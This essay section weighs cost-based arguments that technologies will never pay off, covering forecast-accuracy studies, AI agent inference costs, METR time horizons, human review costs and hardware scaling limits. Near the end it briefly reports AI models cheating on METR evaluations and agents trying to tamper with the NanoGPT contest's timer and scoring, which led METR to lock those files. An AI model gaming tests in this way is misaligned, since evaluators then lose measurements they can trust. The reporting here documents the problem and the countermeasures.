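Clarke's list doesn't show how large that chance is, because he collected only mistakes. Suppose experts have made 1,000 arguments that something would cost too much, and 900 of them were right. People remember half of the 100 mistakes but only 1% of the correct arguments, because a mistake makes a better story than a machine that nobody built. They then remember 50 wrong arguments and nine right ones, and conclude that such arguments fail about 85% of the time, when the true rate is 10%.

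In *Not even wrong* (2020), the technology analyst Benedict Evans argues that calling something a toy has no predictive value, and neither does replying that "people always say that". Sceptics dismissed aircraft and personal computers as toys, but they also dismissed many things that never became anything more. Evans compares the Wright brothers' first aircraft, which flew about 200 metres, with the Bell Rocket Belt, which could carry a person for 21 seconds. The belt burned almost a litre of fuel a second, so engineers knew in 1962 that a half-hour flight would take nearly two tonnes, more than anyone could carry. The aircraft had no comparable limit, and Louis Blériot flew across the English Channel six years after the Wrights' first flight.

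Evans recommends asking what would have to change for the technology to work. That is a much better question, though it does not guarantee a right answer. In 2020 he thought self-driving cars might have reached the limit of existing methods, but driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several American cities.

The software developer Tim Bray wanted to know which features predict a technology's success, so he listed failures as well as successes. *TPSM Losers* (2004) includes interactive television, partly because large-scale video streaming "couldn't be done cheaply enough", and artificial intelligence, which had not noticeably changed the world. Both entries were reasonable in 2004 but would be clearly wrong now. Anyone who collects failures therefore has to decide how long to wait before counting a technology as one.

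### How accurate technology forecasts have been

A better source would be a set of forecasts that somebody collected without regard to how they turned out. Several researchers have tried this:

- Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, reviewed 100 innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had predicted in 1967 for the rest of the century.
- Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, checked about 300 forecasts.
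- Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, applied the same method to forecasts reaching at least ten years ahead, on subjects from technology to population. Of 761 that were clear enough to assess, Mullins could verify 435.
- Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, took 81 predictions about ground warfare in 2020 from publications of the 1990s, including a novel, and had ten senior US Army scientists grade them.

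| Study | What counts as right | Share right |
|---|---|---|
| Albright | It happened before the end of the century | Under 50%, but about 80% in computing and communications |
| Fye and colleagues | It happened close to the predicted date | 38–39% up to ten years ahead, 14% beyond that |
| Mullins | It happened close to the predicted date | 35% overall, 37% for technology |
| Kott and Perconti | A tested system existed, with credit for partial success | 76% overall, 87% for information technology, 65% for physical technology |

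Much of the spread probably comes from how the forecasts were graded. Mullins allowed an error of 30% of the forecast period, so a forecast made in 1990 for 2000 was right if the event happened between 1997 and 2003. Kott and Perconti accepted a working system anywhere in the world, even an experimental one, whether or not it was worth its price. They also deleted the forecasters' caveats and, as they point out, did not count technologies the forecasters missed.

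These studies mostly cover predictions that something will happen, so they provide little direct evidence about predictions that it won't. But they help estimate P(X | not A). If well under half of published long-range technology forecasts come true near their date, 30% is a reasonable starting estimate for a technology whose supporters expect it by a certain year. Some of the misses were events that came early, and Mullins found that forecasters were about as likely to predict a date that was too late as one that was too early.

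The evidence also suggests that computing is easier to forecast than most fields. Albright, Fye and colleagues, and Kott and Perconti all found this, and Albright attributes it to steady trends in the cost and capability of computers that were already visible in 1967. A cost argument about computing that leaves out such a trend deserves less weight than one about a field with no trend.

The evidence on which forecasting methods work best is weaker. In Mullins's data, forecasts based on quantitative trends succeeded 48% of the time and those based on expert opinion 16%, but nearly all the expert forecasts came from a single 1964 RAND report. Fye and colleagues found that experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, and quantitative methods were best at predicting when.

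Luke Muehlhauser, who commissioned Mullins's study for Open Philanthropy, was disappointed by the whole literature. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), he complains that people on both sides of the question argue from a few chosen examples, and that the systematic studies are hard to learn from. Old forecasts are often vague (a 1964 prediction of "reliable weather forecasts" has no clear test) and rarely come with probabilities. There is also usually no simple baseline to show whether the forecasts were difficult, and Muehlhauser found the random baselines used by Fye and colleagues and by Mullins unconvincing. The percentages in the table are therefore too rough to settle a difference between 20% and 30%.

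Cost forecasts are easier to grade. In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (2021), Meng, Way and colleagues compared structured expert surveys with four statistical models that predict cost from either cumulative output or time. They used data up to various past years to forecast costs at most ten years ahead, then checked the forecasts against 2019 costs. The six technologies were nuclear power, solar modules, onshore wind, offshore wind and two kinds of electrolyser (machines that make hydrogen from water).

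The models' ranges contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' ranges did, but both approaches were too pessimistic. According to CORDIS's *How reliable are forecasts of future energy technology costs?*, the median forecasts were above the actual cost for five of the six technologies. Meng and colleagues think policy and market forces changed the whole energy sector in those years, which would make the six results closer to one piece of evidence than six. They also warn against assuming that models always beat experts.

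Forecasts of battery prices were further off. *Using learning curves to guide the energy transition* (2025) cites a collection of 1,100 expert forecasts that pointed to a battery pack price of about $100 per kilowatt-hour in 2050. The market reached that price in 2024.

Experts seem to do better when researchers instead ask them how complex a technology's parts are and how much each site has to customise them. Researchers can then look up how quickly similar products have become cheaper, even if the technology itself has no cost record. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* (2026) reports a test of this method on concentrated solar power, onshore wind and solar panels, in which the projected cost ranges overlapped 83% to 100% with actual costs. The test covered only three technologies, but the method suits cases like fusion, where a forecaster otherwise has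 to guess a learning rate.

### The cases side by side

The table scores the earlier cases on the five premises. "Held" means that events stayed close to what the argument assumed, "failed" means that they did not, and a dash means that the argument did not rest on the premise or that the premise made little difference. The table leaves out reactors and Jevons's coal forecast because neither involved a claim that a technology would never pay. It also leaves out the proof that learning is intractable, which does not depend on prices.

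| Argument | Design | Unit cost | Uses | Quantity | Nobody builds at a loss | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct steamships, 1835 | Failed | Failed | Held | – | Failed | Wrong on range, partly right on profit |
| Atomic power, 1933 | Failed | – | – | – | Failed | Wrong |
| Moon rocket, 1941 | Failed | – | – | – | Failed | Wrong |
| A few computers per country, about 1950 | Failed | Failed | Failed | Failed | Failed | Wrong |
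| Machine translation, 1966 | Failed | Failed | Failed | Failed | Held | Right for decades, then wrong |
| Cheap solar power, about 2010 | Held | Failed | Held | Failed | Failed | Wrong |
| Reusable boosters, 2016–2018 | Held | Held | Failed | Failed | – | Wrong |
| Language models in web search, 2023 | Failed | Failed | Failed | – | – | Wrong |
| AI training trend, 2018–2022 | Failed | Held | – | – | Held | Right on spending, wrong on progress |
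| $100 billion image classifier, 2020 | Failed | – | Failed | – | Held | Right on spending, wrong on accuracy |
| Biological Anchors, 2020 | Failed | Held | – | – | Held | Probably too late |
| Gold from seawater, 1920s | Held | Held | Held | Held | Held | Right |
| Cultured meat, 2021 | Held | In part | Held | Held | In part | Right so far |
| Fusion power, 1983 | In part | Unknown | Held | Held | Held | Undecided |

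Eleven of the fourteen arguments were wrong in some respect, or probably were. That fraction is not a usable estimate of how often such arguments fail, because most of the cases are famous for failing. Even if the fourteen were a random sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 95%. Several of the cases also concern computing, so they share causes, and anyone scoring a premise already knows how the case turned out.

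In nine of the eleven cases, at least two of the argument's premises failed, so a reader who allows for each possible change separately and finds that none is enough by itself can still be badly wrong. The design premise failed in every case except solar power and boosters.

The cases can also help a reader estimate the chance of a flaw, though the figures below are judgements, not measurements. The last column assumes that the reader would otherwise forecast 30% and that the author's figure is close to zero.

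| Kind of argument | Chance of a fatal flaw | Resulting forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Measured cost floor that covers every design | 3% | 1% |
| All known designs, after a long search by many people, for the next few years | 20% | 6% |
| One costed design, for the next ten or twenty years | 60% | 18% |

An argument of the last kind still lowers the forecast from 30% to 18%, which is far from "never". The starting figure should also vary by case. Few people would have given extracting gold from seawater a 30% chance after seeing how little gold the water contained.

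### Questions for a new argument

An error in a multiplier, such as Lardner's coal figure, changes the answer in proportion. An error in an exponent can change it by orders of magnitude, as happened with Campbell's rocket and the image-classifier estimate. An error in a quantity inside a logarithm, such as Carey's spending ceiling, has a much smaller effect.

Learning rates affect cost forecasts through an exponent, and so does the choice of what counts as experience. Suppose the world has installed 100 gigawatts of electrolysers, including one gigawatt of a new type, and that cost falls 20% with each doubling of experience. Builders then add nine gigawatts of the new type. If its makers learn only from their own type, their experience has grown tenfold and the cost falls by 52%. If they already share everything the industry has learned, experience has grown 9% and the cost falls by less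 than 3%. *The structure of technological learning* (2026) found such differences in projections for real electrolysers and argues that this choice deserves as much scrutiny as the learning rate.

Fitted curves can also hide an assumed ceiling. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes how the forecaster Theodore Modis fitted an S-shaped curve to internet use in 2005 and expected it to level off at about 72%. Internet use in the United States is now around 92%. Modis had called the forecast notional, but the example shows why a forecast of levelling off needs a reason besides the shape of the curve.

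A reader could put these questions to any new cost-based impossibility argument:

1. Does the limit apply to every possible design, or only to the ones the author costed?
2. If there is a cost floor, did somebody measure it or assume it?
3. How fast has the unit cost been falling, and how many more doublings of output are realistic?
4. What share of today's revenue comes from uses that an estimate made a few years ago would have missed?
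5. How much more would people buy at the lower price, and does the evidence cover the whole market or only one seller?
6. Who might pay for it at a loss, and for how long?
7. Is the most doubtful quantity a multiplier or an exponent, and what happens to the answer across its plausible range?
8. By what date does the author say it will not happen? An argument that is strong for three years may be weak for twenty.

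## The argument that AI agents cost too much to run

The forecasts of 2018 to 2022 were about training, which a developer pays for once. Since then, much of the improvement in AI has come from letting a trained model compute for longer on each task, and a newer argument is that this will make long tasks too expensive to hand over to AI. The argument mainly concerns agents, language models that work through a task in many steps, for example by writing a program, running it and reading the result before deciding what to do next.

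### Paying again at every use

Each task's share of the training cost shrinks as customers bring more tasks, but its inference cost does not. An agent that uses $20 of computing on one task will use about $20 on the next task like it.

The philosopher Toby Ord thinks that recent training methods have made inference matter more. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and its developer adjusts it to make the kinds of attempt that succeeded more likely. According to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), Ord argues that models gain from this mainly by learning to make good use of longer outputs, so customers get the improvement only if they pay for longer outputs.

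Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025) tries to work out how much agents cost at the limit of their ability. It takes that limit from the time horizon, a measure that METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, gives agents tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and pays skilled people to do most of the same tasks. It then fits a curve relating an agent's chance of success to the time a task takes a person. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance is one half. It indicates how hard the task is, not how long the agent works, since agents usually finish several times faster than people do.

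Ord defined an agent's hourly cost as the cost of attempting a task at its time horizon, divided by the number of hours the task takes a person. If the horizon and the cost of a task at that horizon both triple, the hourly cost stays the same. If the cost grows faster than the horizon, agents become less competitive with people even as their horizons lengthen.

Ord asked METR for its costs and learned that its total spending can be many times what a result required, because METR runs each agent until its performance stops improving, and sometimes far beyond that point. So he instead used a chart METR had published with its test of GPT-5, which plots the task length each agent can manage against the money spent.

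| Worker | Cost per hour of human work |
|---|---|
| Human software engineer | $120 |
| Grok 4 at its cheapest point | $0.40 |
| Grok 4 where its performance levels off | $13 |
| GPT-5 on 45-minute tasks | $13 |
| GPT-5 on 2-hour tasks | $120 |
| o3 at its cheapest point | $40 |
| o3 at its limit, 1.5-hour tasks | $350 |

Attempts by o3 at a 1.5-hour task therefore cost about $525 each, compared with $180 for the engineer, and half of them failed. Ord also found that models with longer horizons tended to cost more per hour, even at their cheapest points. He called this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially, and expected practical uses of agents to fall further and further behind METR's trend.

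Ord's caveats are substantial. The correlation at the cheapest points was weak, the chart covered few models, and he had not plotted hourly cost against release date, which is what the claim is about. METR had only estimated the prices of OpenAI's reasoning models, and Ord suspected the estimates might be several times too high. Only OpenAI's models reach or exceed the engineer's wage in the table. If the estimates were three times too high, o3 at its limit would cost about the same as the engineer and GPT-5 a third as much.

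### Larger tasks and falling prices

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, objects that an agent's bill can grow either because its tasks are longer or because it costs more relative to a human. Suppose an agent does a one-hour task for $12, a tenth of what an engineer would charge. If its successor does an eight-hour task for $96, the bill is eight times as large but still a tenth of the engineer's. If the successor costs $768 instead, its developer has reached the longer horizon by raising the agent's cost to 80% of the engineer's, which leaves almost no room for another such increase. Greenblatt suspected that progress in 2025 was mostly of the first kind, with exceptions such as the systems that reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. This was an informed guess, since his charts used invented data.

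Ord's measure already divides cost by the length of the task, so he did not mistake larger tasks for excessive spending. He and Greenblatt disagree mainly about which part of an agent's cost curve matters. An agent nearly always looks expensive at the end of its curve, where a lot more money buys a little more ability, but a buyer can use it on shorter tasks, where it is cheap.

Epoch AI replies that all the models in Ord's comparison were among the best available when they came out, so the comparison cannot show how quickly the same ability gets cheaper. In April 2025 a model needed about 43 million output tokens to score 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. By December another model needed about 5 million for the same score. Its tokens were more expensive, but the total cost still fell roughly threefold in eight months. Epoch AI estimates, very roughly, that the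 cost of a given ability falls five- to tenfold each year.

This turns the high price into a delay. If an agent costs m times as much as a person and its price falls by a factor of f each year, it matches the person after

log(m) / log(f) years

At $350 an hour and two attempts per success, o3 cost nearly six times as much as the engineer. That gap would close in about 13 months if prices fell fivefold a year, or nine months if they fell tenfold. Ord expected such a wait, and expected it to lengthen. If each year's best agents started out twice as expensive per hour as the previous year's, the wait would grow by four or five months a year. Practical uses would then lag further behind capabilities, but they would keep arriving.

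The fall in price may slow. Epoch AI notes that models below a certain size may never make good general agents, and that small models trained to imitate larger ones tend to be brittle and to do better on benchmarks than elsewhere. The trend also describes the price of a fixed level of ability. Buyers tend to move on to better models, and the average price they pay per token has fallen much more slowly in the OpenRouter data.

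### Tasks longer than the horizon

In February 2026 Margot Stakenborg worked out what agents would cost on tasks well beyond their horizons. The calculation starts from an earlier suggestion of Ord's, that an agent's chance of success declines with task length as a radioactive material decays. If T is the time horizon and t the length of the task, the chance of success is

P = 2^(−t/T)

A task as long as the horizon succeeds half the time, and one twice as long a quarter of the time. Someone who keeps trying until an attempt succeeds needs 1/P attempts on average. If a is the cost of computing per hour of human work, the cost of one success is

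a × t × 2^(t/T)

Stakenborg assumed that an agent takes 80 steps per hour at 22 cents each (so a is $17.60), that its horizon is five hours, and that a person costs $150 an hour. Under these assumptions, an 80-hour task is 16 horizons long and takes 65,536 attempts at about $1,400 each, for a total of $92 million. A person would do the same work for $12,000, so the agent costs about 7,700 times as much.

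The constant risk of failure is doing most of the work here. Gus Hamilton, who reanalysed METR's data, found that a declining risk fits about as well, meaning that an agent which has got through the early part of a task becomes less likely to fail in each later hour. Hamilton used the Weibull distribution, a standard tool for studying when machines break down, and it changes the formula to

P = 2^(−(t/T)^κ)

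The shape parameter κ is 1 when the risk is constant and below 1 when the risk declines. Hamilton estimated κ at 0.6 to 0.9 for leading models and 0.37 for people. With κ at 0.7, the 80-hour task takes 125 attempts and costs $176,000, about 15 times what the person costs. Ord has said that Hamilton is probably right.

The time horizon matters even more than the shape. The table keeps all of Stakenborg's other assumptions and changes only T.

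| Time horizon | Constant risk: attempts | Constant risk: cost | Declining risk (κ = 0.7): attempts | Declining risk: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 65,536 | $92 million | 125 | $176,000 |
| 12 hours | 102 | $143,000 | 14 | $19,000 |
| 17 hours | 26 | $37,000 | 7.8 | $10,900 |
| 40 hours | 4 | $5,600 | 3.1 | $4,300 |

A person still costs $12,000, so if risk declines, the agent becomes cheaper at a horizon of about 17 hours, not counting the cost of checking its work. At 40 hours it is cheaper under either assumption, and the choice between them hardly matters.

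The algebra partly supports Stakenborg's conclusion that cheaper computing could not make long tasks affordable. Halving the price of computing halves the cost, but doubling the horizon T from five hours to ten cuts the cost of the 80-hour task more than sixfold, because T is in the exponent. The forecast therefore depended on how fast T would grow. Assuming it doubles every seven months, Stakenborg calculated that agents would not have a 50% chance of completing month-long tasks until January 2029.

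The 7,700 figure also depends on the agent doing the whole task in one go and starting again from nothing if it fails. Suppose someone can divide the task into sixteen five-hour pieces and check each before the next begins. Each piece then takes two attempts on average, and the computing costs $2,816 in all, even with a five-hour horizon and constant risk. Not all work divides so neatly, and METR chooses tasks that people cannot trivially split into independent parts. But programmers do something close to this when they test each part of a program before building on it.

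Repeated attempts are not independent either. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying therefore helps only on the tasks with mixed results. A mixture of easy and impossible tasks would also produce a declining curve like Hamilton's, even if no agent became more reliable as it went along. A sensible buyer would try once or twice and then hire a person, so the 80-hour task would realistically cost at most about $15,000.

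### Horizons in 2026

Stakenborg's five hours described the best models of late 2025. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists the values in METR's data file as of October 2026:

| Model | 50% horizon (95% interval) | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes |
| GPT-5.2, December 2025 | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes |

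The last column gives a check on whether the risk is constant or declining, though only a rough one because METR fits a different kind of curve. Under constant risk, the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time would be 32% of its 50% horizon, and with κ at 0.7 it would be 20%. For these models it is between 10% and 19%, which fits a declining risk much better. The 50% horizon can also mislead buyers, because it more than doubled between the first and last rows while the 80% horizon grew by less than half.

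By the spring of 2026, METR was running out of hard tasks. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, wrote that METR's tasks were nearly saturated and that the 12-hour figure should not be taken literally. Cotra, who wrote the Biological Anchors report and now works at METR, had guessed in January that the best horizon at year-end would be about 24 hours. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

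Cheating makes the figures even less certain. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested the same way. According to R&D World, the model's time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted the cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR did not consider any of the three a robust measurement. With κ at 0.7, the estimated cost of the 80-hour task ranges from $1,900 to $21,500, depending on which horizon is used.

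In November METR published new measurements that include much longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that time horizons double roughly every 3.6 months. On Stakenborg's seven-month doubling time, models would have reached a 40-hour horizon in November 2027, about a year later than they did. The new tasks differ from the old ones, so the comparison is loose, but the change of method is unlikely to account for a whole year.

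Doubling every 3.6 months is a tenfold increase each year. *METR Time Horizons* (2026) calculated the same pace early in the year and predicted that it would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large share of developers' computing. The November figure shows no slowdown yet.

Two reanalyses suggest that the trend in AI time horizons is more reliable than the individual horizon estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. For a 17-hour horizon, that uncertainty puts the cost of the 80-hour task anywhere between $4,400 and $55,000. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the data for 228 tasks and 26 models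 and found that two-minute and half-hour tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Increasing the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

### Measuring the whole bill

Time horizons don't account for cost, and in July 2026 METR (2026) proposed a measure that does. The expenditure horizon is the budget at which an agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. The agent is better value only below that budget.

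METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible on eight GPUs. Since May 2024, volunteers had cut the time from 45 minutes to under two minutes in 82 steps. METR interviewed two of the most prolific contributors, who estimated that six of their improvements had taken about 140 hours and sped up training by 9.8% in total. It also had a language model estimate the work behind every improvement. METR settled on about 16 hours of work for each 1% gain, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

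METR then set six models to work from the March 2026 record, with 32 GPUs each and up to $10,000 to spend over five days. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but when METR reran their programs, the gains were noise. The other four had expenditure horizons between $600 and $3,300. Opus 4.8 did best with a gain of about 1.5%, and GPT-5.5 gained about 1%. The contest's maintainer would have accepted roughly 70% of their changes, but thought most of them were just fiddling with settings.

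METR's explanation is that agents can make only certain kinds of improvement. They find these quickly and cheaply, then run out, so an agent that beats a person on a budget of $1,000 will not do twice as well with $2,000. This is the same flattening as in Ord's chart, with the cost of experiments included. The agents' contribution was small compared with the $250,000 of human work that METR estimates went into the contest.

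The results depend heavily on the estimate of human cost:

| Assumed human cost of a 1% gain | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

A tenfold change in the assumption moves the horizon of Opus 4.8 by a factor of 120, but METR points out that the ranking of the models barely changes. METR also thinks it probably underestimated the human effort, because it left out earlier research and time spent thinking about ideas in general. A higher human cost would lengthen the agents' horizons. The experiment covered only agents working alone, although most researchers use them as assistants. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* notes that METR did not test newer models such as Opus 5.

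Experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, so the agents' inference was a minor part. *Athanor* (2026) found the same in a four-day campaign in which agents ran AI experiments without supervision. Inference cost $1,074 out of about $11,800, and GPUs for the experiments cost nearly all the rest. An agent that spends 87% of its time waiting for experiments to finish uses few tokens. In this kind of research, a person would have to pay for the experiments too, so the price of inference is a poor guide to whether an agent or a person is cheaper.

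When inference makes up most of the cost, the best result can be poor value. On a set of long research tasks, *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) found that Opus 4.7 scored 0.790 at an average of $89.90 per task, while GPT-5.5 scored 0.772 at $16.50. Looking only at the top score would therefore give a cost more than five times as high for a score about 2% better.

Agents did much better in a more recent test, *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), in which models and 24 human experts designed experiments for eight AI research tasks. A separate agent wrote all the code, and both sides had the same 40 hours of GPU time. The best expert needed 2.3 times as much GPU time as Claude Opus 5.5 to reach the same result (95% interval 1.15 to 4.4), and Claude's cost per run was about a thirtieth of the experts' average. METR had predicted that agents would eventually be the better buy at any budget, and on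 tasks like these that point may already be close. But Jaffe and Sherburn chose tasks with quick feedback that a program could score, and they warn that this may favor the models.

### Who checks the work

Most work needs a person to check it, and Stakenborg thought that this cost, and not computing, would be the real limit. If a reviewer spends a share r of the task's length on each attempt, at a wage w, the cost of one success becomes

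(a + r × w) × t × 2^((t/T)^κ)

With r at 20% and w at $150, review costs $30 for each hour of the task and computing costs $17.60. At a 17-hour horizon, review raises the cost of the 80-hour task from $10,900 to $29,600, about two and a half times what the person would cost. At a 40-hour horizon, the total is $11,700, almost exactly break-even.

Making computing cheaper helps less and less, because each attempt must still be reviewed, which costs a fifth as much as doing the work. Even if computing were free, an agent that needed more than five attempts would cost more than the person. For an 80-hour task, staying within five attempts requires a horizon of at least 24 hours. The break-even horizon falls to 14 hours if review takes only 10% as long as the work, and rises to 36 hours if it takes 30%. This apparent cost floor depends on the 20% figure, which Stakenborg assumed and nobody has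 measured. Rejecting a failed attempt may take only minutes, and the comparison leaves out the cost of having colleagues review human work.

For some work a program can do the checking, which brings r close to zero. The clearest cases are in mathematics, where a proof checker accepts or rejects every step. Anthropic reported in November 2026 that dozens of its agents, under one researcher, had written the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. In October the company Axiom Math announced that its agents had finished a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups, a proof of about 15,000 pages, in 24 days. If the Fermat proof would take a person 2,000 hours, which is probably far too low, the formula for a single uninterrupted attempt gives about a quadrillion attempts, assuming a 40-hour horizon and constant risk. The agents succeeded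 because the checker caught each mistake where it happened, so they had to redo only that part. People still had to make sure that the formal statement meant what mathematicians mean by the theorem, but that takes much less time than reading the proof.

Automatic checks work only if agents cannot fool them. After agents tried to cheat on earlier versions of the NanoGPT contest, METR had to move the timer and the scoring into files the agents could not edit. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI auditor examine every run, then confirmed by hand each case it flagged. These precautions cost money, but mostly once per kind of task, so they are part of the fixed cost.

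Stakenborg's formula combines two numbers that seldom apply to the same work. METR measured its best-known horizons on tasks with automatic checks, where review costs little. Where no such check exists, review is expensive and agents do worse. METR found that their performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in the November tests, METR's staff found none of the evaluations designed by models useful, though the newest models came close to the standard and those of a year earlier had been clearly below it. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met Epoch AI's standard for employees.

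A forecaster should therefore give the cost argument little weight for programming and mathematics that a computer can check, and considerably more for work that only an expert can judge. If carefully reviewing a two-week task of the second kind costs 30% as much as having the expert do it, an agent would need a time horizon of 36 hours, measured by the expert's standards, to save money, even if its computing were free.

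## The argument that hardware and scaling are running out

The dispute over agents was about the cost of running better models. Tim Dettmers, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, doubted that developers would produce many more of them. In *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (2025), he wrote that they had "maybe one, maybe two more years of scaling" left. He knew the hardware well, having written widely used software that fits large models onto small chips by storing their numbers in fewer bits.

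### From the price of moving data to the end of scaling

Dettmers started from the energy needed to move data. A processor has to fetch two numbers before it can multiply them, and fetching a number from a separate memory chip takes on the order of a hundred times as much energy as the multiplication. Smaller transistors make the energy used for arithmetic almost negligible but do little to reduce the energy used to move data. A bigger memory also takes up more space, so the numbers have to travel further.

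He then argued that GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing, reached their best performance per dollar around 2018. On this account, later gains came from features that chipmakers can add only once, such as faster memory and shorter number formats. Formats have already gone from 32 bits per number to 16, then 8, then 4, and two more halvings would leave a single bit.

Each equal improvement in a model also takes many times as much computing as the one before. Developers can afford this while chips are rapidly getting cheaper. If chips stop getting cheaper, developers have to cover the whole increase with bigger budgets, which Dettmers thought they could do for only a year or two.

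The conclusion also depends on the premise that developers improve models mainly by using more computing power. If they can also improve models by using the same amount of computing power more efficiently, progress could continue even if scaling stopped.

Whether the claim about 2018 holds depends on which improvements one counts. Buyers benefit from a shorter number format whether or not chipmakers can repeat that kind of improvement, and the price of computing kept falling. Between 2020 and 2025 it fell at about the rate Biological Anchors had assumed. Dettmers argued that such improvements would run out, and past prices can't settle whether they will.

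### Which machines the limit covers

Physics sets a minimum energy for computing, but current chips use far more. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip of 2022, draws 700 watts and does about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it uses about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules per operation. Erasing one bit at room temperature takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so an operation that erased a thousand bits could in principle use over 200,000 times less energy than the H100 does. Nobody knows how to build such a chip, but the gap means that Dettmers's limit applies to silicon chips with separate memory, not to computing in general.

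The brain is the obvious example of a different design. In a 2015 blog post, Dettmers estimated its computing power at about 10²¹ operations a second, roughly a million times the figure behind the Biological Anchors forecast. By that estimate, one brain matches a million H100s running at full speed. In a forum comment posted as tim_dettmers, he said that the brain runs on about 20 watts and packs its computing many orders of magnitude more densely than any classical computer people will ever be able to design, and that silicon built the same way would overheat.

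If a useful machine needed as much computing as this estimate gives for the brain, building one would be hopeless. Yet by 2025, models running on a few dozen chips were already writing software and solving olympiad problems. The estimate may be too high, or those tasks may use only a little of what a brain does. Either way, we can't infer from it how much computing a useful machine needs.

One reader commented on the post that Dettmers had ignored analog chips, which might be far more efficient than GPUs. No company sells an analog chip that can train a large model, so the objection doesn't affect a forecast for 2027, but it does weaken the "will not" in the post's title, which sets no time limit.

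### Idle chips and old chips

Dan Fu, who leads research on low-level GPU software at the cloud company Together AI, replied to the post a week later. Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) reports that training runs such as those for DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 used only about 20% of the arithmetic their chips could have done, and that inference often used less than 10%. Fu expected that designing software and chips together and training with 4-bit numbers would make much of the unused capacity available.

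Full use would give five times as much training from the same chips. A developer can make that gain only once, and it equals about one year of growth, since training compute for the largest models has been growing about fivefold a year. Chips stand idle partly because they are waiting for data to arrive, so the 20% figure is some evidence for what Dettmers said about moving data, even though Fu used it against his conclusion. They mainly disagree about how far better software can shorten the wait.

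Fu's stronger point is that developers trained the models of late 2025 on chips installed a year or more earlier, and had barely begun to use clusters of more than 100,000 of the newest chips. Those models therefore didn't show the limits of the newest hardware. If Fu was right, the models of 2026 should have been much better even without new chip designs.

### What equal steps in error cost

The claim about diminishing returns is the best supported part of the argument, and a scaling law shows how severe it is. The usual form is

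L = L₀ + A × C^(−s)

Here L is the model's prediction error, or loss, and C is the training compute. L₀ is the error that no amount of compute removes, A depends on the training method, and s measures how quickly the rest of the error falls as compute increases.

Hao and Merrill (2026), in *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs*, collect estimates of how error falls with the size of the model and with the amount of data. Both exponents are often near 0.3. Compute is proportional to size times data, so if a developer increases both together, each grows with the square root of compute, and s is about 0.15. A tenfold increase in compute then leaves 10^(−0.15), or 71%, of the removable error. Starting from a training run that costs $500 million, with no change in methods or prices:

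| Compute | Cost | Removable error left | Error removed by this step | Extra cost per point removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | $500 million | 100 | – | – |
| 10× | $5 billion | 71 | 29 | $160 million |
| 100× | $50 billion | 50 | 21 | $2 billion |
| 1,000× | $500 billion | 35 | 15 | $30 billion |

Halving the error takes a hundredfold increase in compute. Some newer estimates of the exponents are nearer 0.22, and then it takes about 550-fold.

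Real runs behave much like this. The start-up Magic trained four versions of a model, each with about ten times the compute of the last. According to Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), their error in predicting private code fell from 0.246 to 0.222, 0.202 and 0.194 bits per byte. The third run cost about $0.5 million and the fourth about $4 million. If the first run cost a hundredth as much as the third and the second a tenth as much, the extra spending needed to cut the error by 0.01 bits per byte rose from about $19,000 to $225,000 and then to $4.4 million.

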